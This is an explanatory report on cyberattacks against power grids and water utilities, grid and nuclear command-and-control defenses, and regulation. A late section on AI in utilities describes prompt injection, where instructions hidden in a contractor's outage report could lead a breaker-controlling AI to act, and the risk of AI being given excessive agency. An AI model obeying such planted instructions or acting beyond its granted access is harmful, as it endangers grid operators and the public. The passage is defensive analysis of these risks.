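On December 29, 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. The larger plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers and the smaller one serves about 50,000 residents. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson because the hackers seemed to want only destruction. They stole data but demanded no ransom.

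The attackers entered the wind and solar farms' systems through remote-access devices that were exposed to the internet and did not require two-factor authentication. They then attacked the substations that connect the farms to the grid, loading corrupted software onto some controllers, which made them restart endlessly, and deleting files from others. In two cases they also disabled protective relays. Many of these devices still had their default passwords.

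The grid operators could no longer monitor the farms or control them remotely, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, but found that losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time. This attack answers Langner more directly than anything in Ukraine. The attackers reached dozens of sites with similar equipment on a single day, but the sites were together too small to matter to the grid. The result might differ for larger plants or on a day with less spare capacity.

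It isn't clear why the farms kept running. The attackers may have chosen not to stop the turbines, or they may not have understood how. Their methods fit the second explanation. At least some of the destruction was automated, moving through each network's devices in numerical order and stopping when it failed on one. The corrupted software carried a version number that none of the affected sites used, so the attackers had probably obtained the original elsewhere and prepared it without knowing exactly what each site had installed.

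The larger heat-and-power plant had much more warning, because intruders were in its network between March and July 2025, stealing passwords and examining computers that appeared to belong to the control system. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people returned late in the year. On December 29, someone launched malware to erase the plant's data, but security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped the erasure on more than 100 machines. A second attempt that day also failed, and the plant's customers did not lose heat.

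### The turbine that stopped

The attack on the smaller plant went further, and investigators took more than three months to work out what had happened. CERT Polska published the results in August 2026 in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down at about seven in the morning. Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant, so the company assumed one of their engineers had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it already knew of the other attacks.

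The attackers had reached the plant from one of the wind farms. Both sites were on a private mobile network that the local grid operator ran to exchange data with each site. But the network's settings also let the sites contact one another, and a controller at the plant still had its default password. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack that had reached OT through such a network. It found the same settings were common in Poland and believes they are widely used abroad.

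The attackers spent a week exploring the plant's network, mostly around Christmas. They failed to get into its firewall, and they later failed to connect to some of the motor controls, probably because they had mapped the network incompletely. On the day of the attack, they stopped several PLCs and locked them with a password so that staff could not restart them or change their programs.

Staff began recovering at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, by resetting the PLCs to factory settings and reloading the control programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The reset also erased the controllers' logs, which is one reason the investigation took so long. Staff had to choose between preserving the logs and getting the plant running, and they did not yet know they were dealing with a crime.

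This plant was the only Polish target where the attackers are known to have stopped a machine that produces power. They did it about eleven days after first getting into the plant's network, having spent most of that time exploring it, and apparently without deep knowledge of turbines. A PLC in its stopped mode no longer controls the equipment attached to it, whatever that equipment is. Damaging the turbine would have required far more knowledge, as Stuxnet's damage to centrifuges did.

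The evidence that Russia was responsible is strong, but investigators have not settled which Russian agency carried out the attack. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attacks overlapped with those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as linked to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB. ESET and Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to Sandworm, which belongs to a different Russian agency. CERT Polska found some resemblance to Sandworm's earlier malware, but too little to settle the question. One of the data-erasing scripts did not help identify the attackers, because a language model had probably written most of it and it had no distinctive style.

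### A small generator in Britain

In August 2026 *The Telegraph* reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, acknowledged a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator", according to *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026). *The Jerusalem Post* reported that he also wrote that the generator was tiny and nobody had lost power, but would not comment on who was responsible or when and where the incident happened.

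The security company LevelBlue, in *Energy Disruption in UK Critical Infrastructure and the Growing OT Cyber Threat*, cites press accounts of a gas-fired plant of about 15 megawatts that runs when demand is high. Britain typically uses about 30,000 megawatts, so a plant of that size would supply about 0.05% of the total.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on such attacks, has published no technical account. According to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026), the NCSC is understood to have received no reports of outages from regulated power stations. The lack of reports does not contradict the story. Security Buzz's *UK Power Plant Cyberattack Comes Amid Wider OT Security Warnings* recounts that a government source told *The Telegraph* the plant was too small for the reporting rules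 to apply.

It is therefore unknown how the attackers got in, how long they had been there and whether they reached the machinery. They may have stopped the generator themselves, or staff may have found intruders in the office network and shut the plant down as a precaution. In the second case, most of the four days would have been spent checking and cleaning the computers. The case shows that a cyber incident can take a small plant out of service for days, but it doesn't yet show that anyone in Iran took control of a British generator.

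### Wartime blackouts and false alarms

The United States may have caused a blackout in Venezuela in January 2026, during the raid in which US forces captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro. CSIS writes that US Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm, reportedly turned power off and back on to support the raid. President Trump said the blackout was "due to a certain expertise that we have".

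That remark hints at a cyberattack, and a military with years to prepare could plausibly have carried one out. But the remark doesn't specify a method, and American aircraft were also bombing targets around Caracas that night, which alone can cut power. Nobody has published the kind of evidence that exists for Ukraine in 2015, such as operators' accounts or recovered malware.

The war with Iran provides even less evidence. CSIS described Iran's cyber operations in the conflict as limited and disruptive, apart from an attack on the medical technology company Stryker. The reported electricity case involved the British generator, and no official has publicly blamed Iran for it.

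Past blackouts give reason for caution about blaming cyberattacks. The Irish Times repeats a claim that Iran was behind an enormous blackout in Turkey in 2015. European grid operators investigated and found an ordinary cause. Several major lines were out of service, and when one of the remaining lines overloaded and disconnected, the failure cascaded. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, many people suspected hackers, but investigators found that voltage had risen out of control and found no sign of a cyberattack. Both events show that a modern grid can collapse within seconds, but not that an attacker knows how to cause such a collapse.

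### Volt Typhoon and the meaning of access

China's hackers are among those who worry American officials most, although they have not caused any known blackout in the United States. In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI reported that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had broken into the office networks of several American infrastructure operators in communications, energy, transport and water. The group had kept its access to some of these networks for at least five years.

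The intruders were hard to spot because they mostly used stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on the victims' computers, so they looked like ordinary staff. The agencies said the intruders had stolen diagrams and documents about control systems, including relays and switchgear. In one confirmed case, they had moved from the office network to a control system and were in a position to reach a second one.

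The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was pre-positioning itself so that China could disrupt these services in a crisis or war. They based this mainly on the choice of targets, many of which, such as small water utilities, had little intelligence value and were useful only for disruption. China denies involvement, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the American officials present took this as an admission.

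A municipal electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, which serves two small towns, is one of the few Volt Typhoon victims whose story is public. Dragos found that the intruders had been in the utility's network for more than 300 days before they were discovered in late 2023, and had collected data on operating procedures and the layout of the grid. Nobody reported that they had changed anything.

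It is unclear whether the intruders would have succeeded if they had tried to disrupt the power supply. Their long access proves that they could get in and stay hidden, which the Ukrainian attackers also had to do first. It doesn't show that they could get from most of these office networks to the controls, or that their commands would have worked. Testing commands on a live grid risks exposure, so intruders who want to stay hidden have to leave much of their plan untested. They may also lose access when the owner replaces a device or changes a password.

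The absence of a blackout is little comfort, because it is better evidence of China's decisions so far than of its abilities. Sandworm had access for months without causing visible harm before it opened the breakers in 2015, and during that time a victim could have made all the same reassuring arguments.

### Storms, guns and fire

Ordinary causes have produced much longer outages than cyberattacks have. Hurricane Maria cut power to nearly all of Puerto Rico's 1.5 million customers in 2017, and the last of them waited almost a year to get it back. The wind had destroyed poles, lines and towers, and crews had to rebuild them.

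Saboteurs with simple tools have also disrupted electricity supply more than most hackers have. In December 2022, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some of them for four days. In Berlin, arsonists burned power cables in September 2025 and cut off about 50,000 customers, some for around 60 hours. Another fire on January 3, 2026, at a bridge carrying cables over a canal, left about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses without power, some of them until January 7.

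The January fire in Berlin probably did more harm, measured in customer-hours of lost power, than the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine, which took up to nineteen months to prepare. If all 225,000 Ukrainian customers had been without power for the full six hours, they would have lost 1.35 million customer-hours. The same calculation for Berlin, assuming all 45,000 households waited about 100 hours, gives 4.5 million. Both figures are too high because many customers got power back earlier.

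Physical attacks can also fail to cut power. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, but operators avoided a blackout by rerouting power. Repairs took nearly a month.

Cyberattacks still have some advantages over physical sabotage. The people who attacked Poland hit dozens of sites in a day and probably never entered the country, whereas an arsonist has to be at the scene and can burn only one cable bridge at a time. A government may also prefer an attack that it can deny and, as reportedly happened in Venezuela, reverse.

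### Why the outages were short

| Attack | Time inside beforehand | Customers without power | Length of outage | How service returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Up to 19 months | About 225,000 | Up to about six hours | Crews closed breakers by hand |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | About six months | Part of Kyiv | A little over an hour | Staff switched to manual control |
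| Ukraine, April 2022 | About two months | None, according to officials | None, according to officials | Defenders found the malware in time |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | At least four months | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Poland, December 2025 | From weeks to possibly nine months | None | None for customers | Staff reloaded controllers from backups at one plant |
| Britain, July 2026 | Unknown | None | Four days for the generator, reportedly | Unknown |

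When the attackers in these cases managed to cut power, they did so by switching off working equipment, which staff could switch back on. The only apparent attempt at lasting damage of the kind seen in the Aurora test came in 2016, and it failed. The attackers were better at destroying computers and control devices than at damaging grid equipment. This made recovery more work for the companies, but they could restore power to customers before replacing the computers.

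AI could plausibly shorten the preparation, much of which went into collecting passwords and working out how the systems were connected. It would help much less with keeping the power off once crews were on their way to the substations.

The published cases are also a biased sample. The Polish plant almost recorded its attack as a contractor's mistake, and the British generator was too small to have to report one. Small incidents like these are probably more common than the record suggests. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said the agency had dealt with more than 200 cyber incidents affecting British infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed about three-quarters were linked to states. Very few led to any publicly known loss of service. A long citywide blackout would be much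 harder to miss, although the grid's owners might not realize at first that hackers had caused it.

Other utilities may not recover as quickly as Ukraine's did in 2015. The Ukrainian companies had crews who knew how to run substations by hand, and enough of them to reach more than 50 sites in an evening. A utility that has automated its substations and cut its field staff might need much longer, especially if an attack came during a storm, when every crew was already out.

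## How grid control systems are separated from other networks, and where the separation fails

Manual operation was the last of several protections for Ukraine's grid in 2015. Intruders had already got past the others, and crews had to close breakers by hand to restore power. Some protections keep intruders out of the control network, while others limit what a bad command can do or help staff restore power afterward. Many of the known failures begin with a connection that someone opened for convenience and left open.

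### Keeping intruders out

Segmentation, the basic defense against intrusion, divides a network into zones with a firewall at each crossing. The firewalls block any traffic the owner has not approved, though AI agents have crossed between zones in some simulated networks. Because the firewalls have to let engineers through, an attacker with an engineer's stolen password can get through too.

A one-way data link, or data diode, is stricter. It is typically an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Measurements can leave the control network but nothing can come back through the link, even if the software on either side has flaws. The measurements still end up on an office network, where an intruder may read them and learn about the system. The manufacturer also can't log in through the link to fix a fault, and staff must bring in updates some other way,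 often on a memory stick.

Many utilities therefore allow remote access and try to control it. An engineer logs in to a computer between the networks, using a password and a second factor such as a code from a phone, and works from there. The utility records the session and can cut it off. The engineer should also have a separate account for the control network, with a password that works nowhere else. The Ukrainian companies did not require a second factor in 2015, so the attackers could log in with stolen passwords alone.

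An attack on a company's office computers can interrupt service even if its control network stays separate. In 2021 criminals locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and demanded a ransom. The company shut down its pipeline for five days to contain the attack, and the shutdown affected about 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel supply, according to Abrahams and Williams of CSIS. There is no public evidence that the criminals reached the pipeline's control network.

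### Limiting the damage and recovering

Hard-wired protection blocks the third step, which is changing what the system does. Many older steam turbines have a spring-loaded bolt that flies outward if the shaft spins too fast and trips a lever that shuts off the steam. This mechanism has no software, so an attacker can't reprogram it. Digital relays are more precise and easier to adjust, so utilities have installed them widely, but the Aurora test showed what an attacker can do with an adjustable relay.

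Some PLCs have a physical key that blocks reprogramming, like the keys that staff at the Saudi refinery left in the wrong position. Turning the key after an intrusion also locks in anything the intruder has already changed, so staff have to check the program first.

The remaining protections, manual operation and spare equipment, make it harder for an attacker to prolong the harm. Manual operation requires people who have practiced it. The spares include programmable logic controllers (PLCs), clean copies of their programs, and transformers, which can take years to replace.

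If a whole region loses power, operators also need a restart plan. Most power stations can't start by themselves because their pumps and fans need power from the grid. Operators begin with a few that can, typically hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own diesel generators. They use these to energize a line to a larger station, add customers in small blocks to keep the frequency steady, and gradually connect the restored areas. US rules require owners to test the starting units at least every three years, but a successful test of one unit is little evidence that operators could restart a region in a crisis. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, operators narrowly avoided needing the state's starting units, most of which broke down or ran short of power at some point.

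### What the rules require

In the United States and much of Canada, owners of the high-voltage grid must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded regulator, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. Fines can exceed a million dollars per violation per day. The requirements are stricter for systems whose loss could cause more damage.

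| Category | What it mainly covers | What the owner must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High impact | Control centers that run large parts of the grid | Follow the full set of rules |
| Medium impact | The highest-voltage substations, and computers that could affect 1,500 megawatts at one power station | Follow most of the same rules, with fewer for sites that have no outside network connection |
| Low impact | The rest of the high-voltage grid | Limit connections to necessary ones, control physical access and plan for incidents |
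| Outside the standards | Most local distribution and many small generators | Follow state rules, if there are any |

The full rules include most of the protections against intrusion. Owners must put their critical systems behind a defined electronic perimeter, route remote users through an intermediate computer with two-factor authentication, and change default passwords. They must check for new security patches every 35 days and end a dismissed employee's remote access within 24 hours. In 2025 FERC approved a rule requiring owners to monitor for suspicious traffic inside the perimeter, which could help them catch intruders like Volt Typhoon who log in with stolen passwords. The first compliance deadline is in 2028.

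Owners of low-impact systems must list their sites but not the individual systems at each site, which makes it easier to lose track of a connection. Since April 2026, the rules have also required them to be able to detect and cut off vendors' remote access.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2019 that FERC had approved the 1,500-megawatt threshold without evaluating the risk of a coordinated attack on dispersed sites. Someone who took over ten 300-megawatt plants would control twice that amount without compromising a medium-impact system. In 2021, GAO found that distribution networks were becoming more exposed as utilities added remote controls and links to office networks, and that nobody understood well how much harm an attack on distribution could do. The attacks on Ukraine and Poland provide some of the little evidence available.

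IEC 62443, an international series of standards, covers all industrial control systems and sets requirements for manufacturers and installers as well as owners. Owners who follow it divide a plant into zones and choose a security level for each, from level 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to level 4 (protection against attackers with ample resources and specialist knowledge). An owner can therefore require much stronger protection around a turbine's safety system than around a weather station. The series is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

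The European Union's NIS2 directive is binding and covers electricity distribution as well as transmission and generation. Organizations must manage risks from their suppliers, warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and hold senior managers responsible. The most important organizations face fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But NIS2 generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and modest revenue, so the owner of a solar farm can be exempt. The 27 member states were supposed to put the directive into national law by October 2024, but 19 had not fully done so by May 2025.

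### Connections nobody was watching

In July 2025, CISA and the US Coast Guard described a search for intruders at an unnamed American infrastructure organization. They found no intruders, but they did find many workstations sharing an administrator account, passwords stored in plain text, and ordinary office accounts that could reach part of the control network. This is one organization, and it had invited the inspectors, so it may well have been more careful than most.

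Some connections bypass the perimeter. An expert commenting for SANS, the security training institute, wrote that staff create many links between OT and public networks for convenience, sometimes without management knowing. The expert added that these links rarely have strong logins. A weakness in an outside network can also expose a utility that depends on it, as happened at the Polish heat-and-power plant.

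The growth of solar panels and batteries has added internet connections that the local utility may not control. Their inverters, which convert their output to the grid's alternating current, often connect over the internet to the manufacturer, which can monitor them and update their software. The utility's own network zones don't protect these connections. In 2025 the security company Forescout reported 46 new flaws in the products of three large solar manufacturers, some of which could have let an attacker take over inverters.

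A 2025 report by the consultancy DNV for the trade group SolarPower Europe estimated that losing control of three gigawatts of solar power could have serious consequences for Europe's grid. That is about the largest sudden loss that operators of the continental grid plan for. More than a dozen manufacturers each had remote access to more than three gigawatts. However, an attacker who got into a manufacturer's system might not be able to command all its inverters at once, and nobody has demonstrated an attack on this scale.

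Inverters have been shut down remotely at least once. Reuters reported in May 2025 that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers. Reuters could not establish how many inverters stopped. It also reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, but nobody has published the technical evidence. Lithuania has banned Chinese companies from remotely controlling its larger solar, wind and battery sites.

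### The attacks on American water systems

In the summer of 2026, hackers attacked a series of American water utilities, most of them small. They targeted 30 or more municipal systems in Minnesota on July 26 and 27 (Akoto 2026, *How hackers attack municipal water systems*), and other states soon reported similar attacks.

The attackers reached PLCs that were directly exposed to the internet, then changed their passwords and network addresses. Staff could no longer see what the PLCs were doing and in some cases could not control the equipment. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert the FBI and EPA issued on July 30, lists flooding and loss of pressure among the effects. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so some towns told residents to boil their water. At least one organization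 also found changes to its control programs.

The harm depended on whether a PLC controlled the equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. Some utilities had to run their systems by hand for a sustained period.

*CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the PLCs were attached to cellular modems with no firewall in between. CISA (2026) warned that even well-run utilities should check for such modems, because an employee, vendor or installer may have fitted one without recording it, and routine scans can miss it. The FBI and EPA also noticed that outside contractors had given several victims similar network setups. Attackers who understood one customer's setup could try the same approach on the others, an effect Langner had expected from standard equipment.

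In August, CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water utility systems that had been targeted in July. One utility can have several such systems, so the number of utilities may be lower than the headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) states. Officials suspect Iran-backed hackers, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*.

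CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese trade report on warnings from security experts, says that as of mid-August there was no evidence that the attackers had used AI in the July water attacks. Most of the victims were small community systems whose PLCs were online with default or weak passwords, so the attackers probably did not need AI to get in. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that CISA warned on August 19 that hackers were using AI-generated code against a type of device involved in the water attacks. That makes AI involvement in July more plausible but doesn't show that it happened.

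US agencies had warned about attacks on exposed PLCs in an April advisory, which they updated on July 22, four days before the Minnesota attacks began. But a small utility may have nobody whose job is to read such advisories, let alone find an undocumented modem. The EPA had earlier tried to require basic cybersecurity at water utilities, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. The country has nearly 170,000 water systems. A volunteer center that opened in August had heard from more than 100 of them by late November, according to *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026).

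Udinmwen (2026), in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, reports that hundreds of water controllers were still open to the internet in late November, and that contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realizing it. The lack of fixes matters less than the headline suggests, because the attackers mostly did not exploit complicated flaws.

The April advisory also addressed the energy industry, which uses similar controllers. Small electric utilities and rural cooperatives still need technical help, according to Abrahams and Williams, and many fall outside the strictest CIP rules. The same attack on a grid would probably do less immediate harm than the number of affected sites would suggest, because a breaker generally stays in its current position when the computer that reports on it goes offline. The Polish wind farms kept generating after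 attackers disabled their controllers. But grid operators would be unable to monitor the affected sites remotely and would have to send crews if something else went wrong.

### Where utilities are letting AI in

Utilities have mostly given AI access to data rather than equipment. In an International Energy Agency survey cited in CSIS's *AI for the Grid*, 70 percent of grid operators said they used AI for planning and managing their equipment, and 23 percent used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators doubted they could rely on AI for critical decisions and preferred to use it for advice. AI has spread fast since the survey, so current use is probably higher.

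The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California uses a language model to search its large archive of technical documents. California's grid operator planned in 2025 to test another that reads reports of equipment outages. Neither task involves controlling circuit breakers.

Other uses of AI come closer to grid operations. Grid operators have traditionally set a fixed, cautious limit on how much power each transmission line may carry. Wind and cool air let a line carry more, and AI can use detailed weather data to raise or lower the limit through the day. CSIS says congested lines cost the United States more than $20 billion a year, so there is a strong incentive to adjust limits this way.

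AI can also coordinate "virtual power plants", which combine thousands or millions of home batteries, electric cars and thermostats and manage them as one power station. The Department of Energy projects that these could meet 10 to 20 percent of peak demand by 2030. The software has to send commands to the devices, and there are far too many for a person to approve each one.

Guidance from CISA and its partner agencies sets out four principles for using AI in operational technology. Owners should understand the risks of AI and train their staff, decide whether a particular use is worth those risks, set up governance and testing, and build oversight and safety into the system. The agencies want owners to keep a person in the loop, monitor the model's performance continuously, and plan how to respond when it fails. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They recommend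 sending selected data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI does not need a standing connection into the network.

The guidance is voluntary, and it leaves the owner to decide how much human attention counts as oversight. That is hard to judge because an operator who approves two hundred good recommendations in a row may stop reading them.

### Reading and commanding

Suppose a utility gives an AI read-only access to measurements and maintenance records from its Alder Road substation. An attacker who takes over the AI gets an accurate, current picture of the site, which helps with the first step of an attack. The utility can't take that knowledge back, though it can change its passwords and some of its settings. To cut power, the attacker must still gain access to the controls or persuade an operator to do something harmful.

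If the AI can open breakers, an attacker who takes it over can reach the third step. The AI could also open them in error, with no attacker involved. Relays and hard-wired protection would still apply, and an operator could reverse the command. But the AI might send hundreds of commands to many substations before anybody noticed the first, and utilities that use the same model might have the same error on the same day.

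Security specialists increasingly worry about giving AI this kind of authority. SANS reports that the OWASP GenAI Security Project, which ranks the risks of applications built on language models, moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third in its latest list. The term covers giving a model more power to act than its job requires. The top risk is still prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or message that the model reads, such as a contractor's outage report. An AI that can only read and summarize the report would probably produce a misleading summary, but one that controls the breakers might carry out the instructions.

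The boundary is less clear in practice, because an AI that can't control equipment can still affect what the equipment does. If it sets a line's limit too high on a hot, still day, operators may send too much power through the line. The line heats up, stretches and sags, and if it touches a tree, a relay disconnects it. The power it carried then shifts to other lines. Overgrown trees and sagging lines helped start the 2003 blackout, with no attacker involved. An AI whose forecasts feed straight into the software that schedules generators has similar influence, even if its access is officially read-only.

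Telling a model not to send commands is a weak way to enforce read-only access, since an attacker's instructions may override the utility's. Account permissions are better, but some older industrial protocols have no logins, so any computer that can read data from a programmable logic controller can also send it commands. In that case, it is safer to copy the readings through a one-way link to a separate database and let the AI work from the copy.

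## Nuclear command and control: what official reviews, accidents and studies show

Hackers have cut off electricity several times, but no cyberattack is publicly confirmed to have launched a nuclear weapon, stopped a launch order or made a government believe it was under nuclear attack. The public evidence about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comes mostly from accidents, official reviews and people who have worked with these systems, and nearly all of it concerns the United States.

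### From warning to launch

American NC3 has to meet two competing requirements. The armed forces must always be able to launch nuclear weapons when the president orders it, and they must never launch them without that order. *On the Precipice* (2026), by the former Pentagon adviser Peter Hays, describes how the system would work during a large attack.

Satellites would detect the heat of the missiles' engines soon after launch, and radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain would pick up the missiles later in flight. Officers would compare the satellite and radar data and hold a series of conference calls, bringing in more senior people as the evidence grew stronger. All of this might have to happen within 15 to 30 minutes if a missile came from another continent, or within a few minutes if it came from a submarine near the coast.

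A president who decided to respond would use codes printed on a card to prove their identity, then choose from a set of plans that a military aide carries in a briefcase. The Pentagon's command center would turn the choice into a short coded order, called an Emergency Action Message, and send it over several channels at once, including satellites and radio. Aircraft that trail long antenna wires can transmit at very low frequencies, which reach submarines underwater. The same aircraft can launch land-based missiles if the ground control centers stop working.

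*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls NC3 a patchwork that grew over decades out of separate programs. That makes it very hard to test all of the estimated 250 systems together. But it also means an order can reach the forces by several routes, so an attacker would have to disable many different systems to cut a president off from them.

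### Codes, pairs of people and old machines

A crew that receives an order checks it against sealed codes it already holds. Two people must confirm the order and act on it, and nobody knows enough to arm or launch a weapon alone. Most American weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Hays notes that the locks' designers meant them to slow the process so that people have a last chance to catch a mistake.

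The United States also separates the job of judging whether an attack is under way from that of responding to it. NORAD, a joint U.S.-Canadian command, assesses the warning data. U.S. Strategic Command, which is in charge of the nuclear forces, carries out the president's orders. A mistake at NORAD can therefore put forces on alert, but it doesn't start a launch.

The age of the equipment has provided some protection. In 2016 GAO reported that one system for coordinating nuclear forces still ran on a 1970s computer with eight-inch floppy disks. A hacker abroad would have trouble even connecting to such a machine.

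Isolation does not always keep attackers out, as Stuxnet showed when it reached Natanz. Spies have also compromised equipment much simpler than a computer. Starting in the late 1970s, Soviet intelligence bugged 16 IBM typewriters in American diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad and collected every keystroke. The United States found out only because a friendly intelligence service tipped it off, according to *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the secretary of defense.

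### Four kinds of failure

A successful attack on NC3 could have at least four different results, and they require very different things of the attacker.

| Failure | What an attacker would need | Closest public evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorized launch | Control of a weapon, or an order that crews accept as genuine | A reported flaw at a Navy radio transmitter in the 1990s |
| Blocked order | Broken communications or disabled missiles | The loss of contact with 50 missiles in 2010 |
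| False warning | Corrupted information | The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 |
| Lost confidence | A fault or intrusion that leaders know about, or a believable claim of one | Reactions to the 2010 failure, and the Defense Science Board's findings |

An unauthorized launch is the only one of these failures that requires control of a weapon or its operators. An attacker could cause the others entirely through information and communications, which hackers and AI systems are best at reaching. That wouldn't necessarily be easy, since blocking an order to one group of missiles, for example, would achieve little if the submarines still received theirs.

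### When the screens showed an attack

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers held an emergency conference and checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. Fighter planes took off, but the officers ended the alarm within minutes, without moving to the next, more serious conference.

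The next false alarm came in June 1980. The number of incoming missiles on the displays changed erratically, and bomber crews started their engines. Engineers eventually traced the fault to a failed computer chip that cost less than a dollar. The same chip caused a second false alarm three days after the first. Hays writes that these incidents led the Pentagon to issue its guidance on using two independent kinds of sensor.

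Neither incident was a cyberattack, but they are the best evidence that wrong data can put nuclear forces on alert even when nobody has tampered with a weapon. An intruder could in principle cause deliberately the kind of false alarm that the exercise data caused by accident, though the incidents don't show how an intruder would get in. Both alerts ended quickly, partly because the false data contradicted the sensors and partly because there was no crisis at the time to make an attack seem likely. An intruder might produce more consistent false data than a broken chip did, and could do so during a crisis.

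Both faults were in computers that handled the warning data, and the sensors were working properly. Using independent sensors protects against errors in any one of them, but not against a fault in a computer they share. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the satellites and the radars each give a ten-minute false alarm once every 100 days. If their errors are unrelated, only about one satellite alarm in 7,200 will overlap with a radar alarm, so the two will agree on a false attack about once in 2,000 years. But if all the data also pass through one computer that fails once every ten years and puts imaginary missiles on the screen, false attacks will appear every ten years, however good the sensors are. People will catch them only if they can still look at the original data.

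### Fifty missiles out of contact

Early on October 23, 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the country's land-based nuclear missile force. According to VICE News, an officer called a remote command center and admitted that the crews had no idea what was happening.

Five underground control centers shared a communications system with these missiles and regularly queried each one about its condition. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the queries had fallen out of sequence and jammed the system. One center "didn't wait to take its turn," he said in Cronk (2010), *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*. The crews needed about 45 minutes to isolate the problem.

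Investigators suspected a faulty circuit board. DefenceTalk reported that the same type of part had failed at two other control centers in the late 1990s, and that troops sent to inspect the missile sites found no damage or sabotage. The inspection was sensible because, as Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) explains, missiles that lose contact in this way may also stop sending intruder alerts.

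The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) reported that officials saw no sign of hacking and insisted that nobody could have launched the missiles by accident. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the Air Force also maintained it had never lost the ability to launch them. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and prominent critic of nuclear policy, disagreed in a *New York Times* essay that Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted in 2017 as *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*. He wrote that the crews could not have fired the missiles on the president's orders, or known whether an enemy was trying to launch them. Both accounts may be right, because the underground crews had lost contact with the missiles but a crew in an aircraft could probably have sent the launch command by radio.

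The outage shows that one faulty part can cut off 50 missiles that share a network. It is weak evidence that an attacker could block a president's order, because the other 400 land-based missiles, the submarines and the bombers were unaffected. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to disable far more of the system and keep it disabled throughout a crisis.

The outage is better evidence of how a technical fault can damage confidence. John Noonan, a former launch officer at the base, called it "a big deal, no matter what the Administration says," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 300 shifts of 24 hours each, he had seen crews lose contact with a single missile three or four times, but never with 50 at once. For most of an hour, nobody on duty could be certain of the cause.

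President Obama ordered a review of cyber weaknesses after the outage. Blair wrote, in a passage that Hot Air quoted in 2017 under the title *Why our nuclear weapons can be hacked*, that investigators had found internet connections through which hackers might have shut down the Minuteman missiles' guidance systems. A shutdown would have taken days or weeks to repair and would have been a much more serious way of blocking an order than the jammed network was. Blair's account is plausible, and he indicated that the Air Force had fixed the flaw, but the government has not published the review.

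### Could an outsider launch a weapon?

Blair also reported the flaw that comes closest to allowing an unauthorized launch. In the mid-1990s, he wrote, the Pentagon discovered that outsiders could have broken through a firewall and gained control of a radio transmitter in Maine that the Navy used to send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews had to confirm any unexpected order through a second source before acting on it.

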